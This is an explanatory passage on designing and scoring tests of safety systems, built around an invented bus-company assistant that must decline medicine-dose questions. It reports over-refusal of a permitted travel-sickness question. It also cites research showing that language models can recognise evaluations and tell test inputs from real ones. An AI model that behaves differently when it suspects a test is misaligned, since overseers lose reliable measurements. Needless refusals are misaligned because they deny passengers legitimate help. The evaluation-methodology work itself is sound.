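To test a surge like the one in the San Francisco power cut, testers have to send many requests at once. Because those requests delay one another, the whole surge counts as one trial.

### A complete test of the assistant

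In this invented example, the bus company tests whether its assistant declines questions about medicine doses. Engineers first switched off the safeguards on a private copy and asked it for doses. The earliest dose appeared 3.4 seconds after the phone sent the question, so they set a response window of 3 seconds. They wrote down the rest of the test before sending any messages:

| | Decision |
|---|---|
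| **Kinds of input** | A direct question about a dose, and a conversation that reaches the dose in its third message |
| **Required response** | Decline, show no dose and suggest asking a pharmacist |
| **Timing** | On the tester's phone, from sending the question to the last word of the refusal |
| **Pass mark** | At most 2 failures in 628 trials, for each kind separately |
| **False alarms** | At most 1% of acceptable messages, with 95% confidence |
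| **Injection** | Ordinary phones and the public website, with a label that only the refund software and the logs can read |
| **Schedule** | Random times over four weeks, with more trials when passengers send more messages |
| **Limits on harm** | At most 1% of messages, and an automatic stop if passengers wait more than 5 seconds on average |

Testers draw the questions at random from a large collection based on what passengers have asked, and use each one once. If the assistant refuses a message before the conversation reaches the dose, they discard the trial, record a false alarm and move on to the next conversation. This happens 17 times. They send about 90 of the roughly 10,000 daily messages.

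| | Direct question | Third message |
|---|---|---|
| **Trials** | 628 | 628 |
| **In time** | 626 | 618 |
| **Late** | 1 | 1 |
| **Missed** | 0 | 9 |
| **Detected but wrongly handled** | 1 | 0 |
| **Median detection delay** | 0.2 s | 0.9 s |
| **Median response time** | 1.2 s | 1.9 s |
| **Time by which 99% of trials were complete** | 2.3 s | Never |
| **Failures** | 2 | 10 |
| **Result** | Pass | Fail |

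The wrongly handled case was a prompt refusal that sent the passenger to the lost-property office.

To measure false alarms in normal operation, staff read 2,000 acceptable messages, chosen at random from the same four weeks, without seeing the assistant's replies. The assistant had refused 12 of them, or 0.6%. With 95% confidence, the true rate is at most 0.97%, so the assistant passes this part. However, the overall rate doesn't show that the assistant refused one permitted question more often. All 17 discarded conversations ended at the second message, which asked which tablets help with travel sickness. The assistant refused that question in 17 of 645 conversations, or 2.6%.

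The claim covers both kinds of question, so the verdict is a fail. Nine of the ten failures in the second column are misses, and the logs show that the input classifier read each message separately. The engineers can give the classifier the whole conversation and then repeat the test with new questions, because they used the old ones to find the fault.

Two common scoring mistakes would have turned this fail into a pass. One is to leave out the misses, which a program that analyses response times may do because a miss has no response time. That would leave 619 trials of the second kind with one late response, more than the 473 needed for the 99% claim. Testers should instead give each miss an infinite response time, because the response never came. The table therefore has no time by which 99% of those trials were complete, since only 619 of the 628, or 98.6%, were ever completed.

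The other mistake is to pool the two kinds. Even for the pooled trials, 12 failures out of 1,256 are too many to support the claim with 95% confidence, although the pooled rate of 99.04% in time looks like a pass.

### When to repeat the test

Factories have a standard way to decide how often to test a safety system that rarely has to act. A shut-off valve can stick without anyone noticing until the day it has to close. Engineers therefore carry out *proof tests*, which operate the system on purpose to reveal hidden failures. If such failures occur at a rate λ and the engineers test at intervals of T, a failure stays hidden for half an interval on average. The average probability that the system doesn't work when needed is therefore about

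λ × T / 2.

Suppose each bus has a sensor for deep water that fails unnoticed once in ten years on average. With a yearly test, the chance that the sensor is broken when the bus reaches a flood is 0.1 × 1 / 2, or 5%. With a monthly test, the chance is 0.4%. If the company requires a timely response in 99% of floods, a yearly test is far too infrequent, even if a working sensor never misses deep water.

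Testing only part of a system has a limited effect, however often the test is run. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes a valve with 0.016 dangerous failures a year and a full test every four years, which gives a 3.2% chance that the valve fails when needed. Partial tests can find just over half of those failures, and running one every three months reduces the chance to 1.5%. Even hourly partial tests couldn't bring it below 1.4%, because the remaining failures stay hidden until the full test. The bus has the same problem if it checks its water sensor every morning but never checks that an alarm applies the brakes.

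HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* gives reasons for leaving parts out of a test. Some components can't survive a test, others can't be tested while the plant is running, and some tests would expose workers to other hazards.

The formula applies only if real emergencies are much rarer than tests. HSE expresses this as D × T ≪ 1, where D is how often the system has to act and T is the time between tests. For a bus that meets deep water once in 20 years and is tested yearly, D × T is 0.05, which is acceptable. For a bus that meets fog 50 times a year, it is 50, so a broken fog detector would probably meet real fog long before the next test. For systems used this often, engineers state the failure rate per hour instead. The bus company would do better to compare its fog alarms with weather-station records every day.

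Software is more likely to stop working because somebody changed something, such as the model, a threshold, the camera or the staff rota, than because of wear. The company should therefore test after each change as well as at regular intervals. It may not need all 628 trials every time. If a change disables the classifier completely, the first few trials will reveal it. If a change raises the failure rate from 0.2% to 3%, 20 trials have only a 46% chance of including a failure, but 100 have a 95% chance. The company could run 100 trials after a small change and the full test if any of them fails. If the failure rate is still 0.2%, it would run the full test needlessly about 18% of the time.

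### How live tests mislead

*AI systems can recognise injected inputs as tests.* *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve language models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. The models separated the two with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading developers did best in its family. Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of recognising a test far more often in ordinary evaluations than in replayed real conversations, where the rate was similar to that in real traffic. In a live test, the clues might be perfect spelling, accounts without bookings or messages sent exactly on the hour.

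Testers can check for this by comparing how often the model mentions being tested in trials and in ordinary use, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does for one developer's safety evaluations. This misses any suspicion that the model doesn't state. Testers can also train a simple classifier to tell their messages from passengers' messages, and rewrite their own until the classifier can't separate the two. Rewriting won't help if the task itself suggests a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that a model may reasonably suspect a test when it meets a high-stakes task that nobody yet gives to models in practice. Questions about travel-sickness tablets don't have this problem, because passengers really do ask them.

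Even a detector that can't reason about tests can learn to recognize features specific to test inputs. If the company retrains its fog detector on recordings that include artificial fog, the detector may learn the texture of the artificial fog and get no better at detecting real fog. The company should therefore keep injected inputs out of the training data.

*Staff behave differently when they expect a test.* If the trials always come on the first Monday of the month, the operators will be ready then. Random times solve this, but frequent tests can also make people generally more alert. People often miss things they rarely see, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* investigates how occasional test items reduce this tendency. The extra alertness is good for safety and is one reason airports use threat image projection. But a company that stops testing after a good result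 may lose some of the performance it measured.

*Testing only in quiet hours can understate the failure rate.* Netflix's rule of testing from 9 to 5 protects customers, but the results don't show what happens at night, when fewer engineers are on duty. Suppose 8% of the assistant's responses fail during the busiest two hours of the day, when 30% of the messages arrive, and 0.2% fail the rest of the time. The overall failure rate is 2.5%, but the assistant would still have an 87% chance of passing a test of 628 trials that avoided those two hours. The company could first run trials in quiet hours to find out whether they do any harm, then run the scored test at all hours with extra staff on call.

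*Easy cases raise the score*, as the nearly empty bags did at the airport. For the bus, the easy case is probably thick fog, which a detector could catch every time while missing fog at 140 metres. An injected fault can also differ from the faults that occur in real use. Netflix made one of its components return errors, and the rest of the service coped well. In a later real incident, that component's servers were all missing from the directory that other components use to find them, which the experiment had not reproduced.

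*People change the rules after seeing the results.* The bus company might notice that one refusal took 3.2 seconds and decide that 3.5 would have been a fair window, or conclude that some of the nine misses were not really questions about doses. Williams and colleagues guarded against this by recording their hypotheses and freezing their predictions before they looked at the results. They reported that the results did not support one of the hypotheses, which was that their method would predict misbehaviour better than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model.

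Repeating a failed test until the system passes has the same effect as moving the pass mark. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing each test, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. The company should therefore record every test it starts, including those it stops early. If the company concludes the window was too strict, it can change the window, giving a reason based on when harm occurs, and run a new test against the new window.
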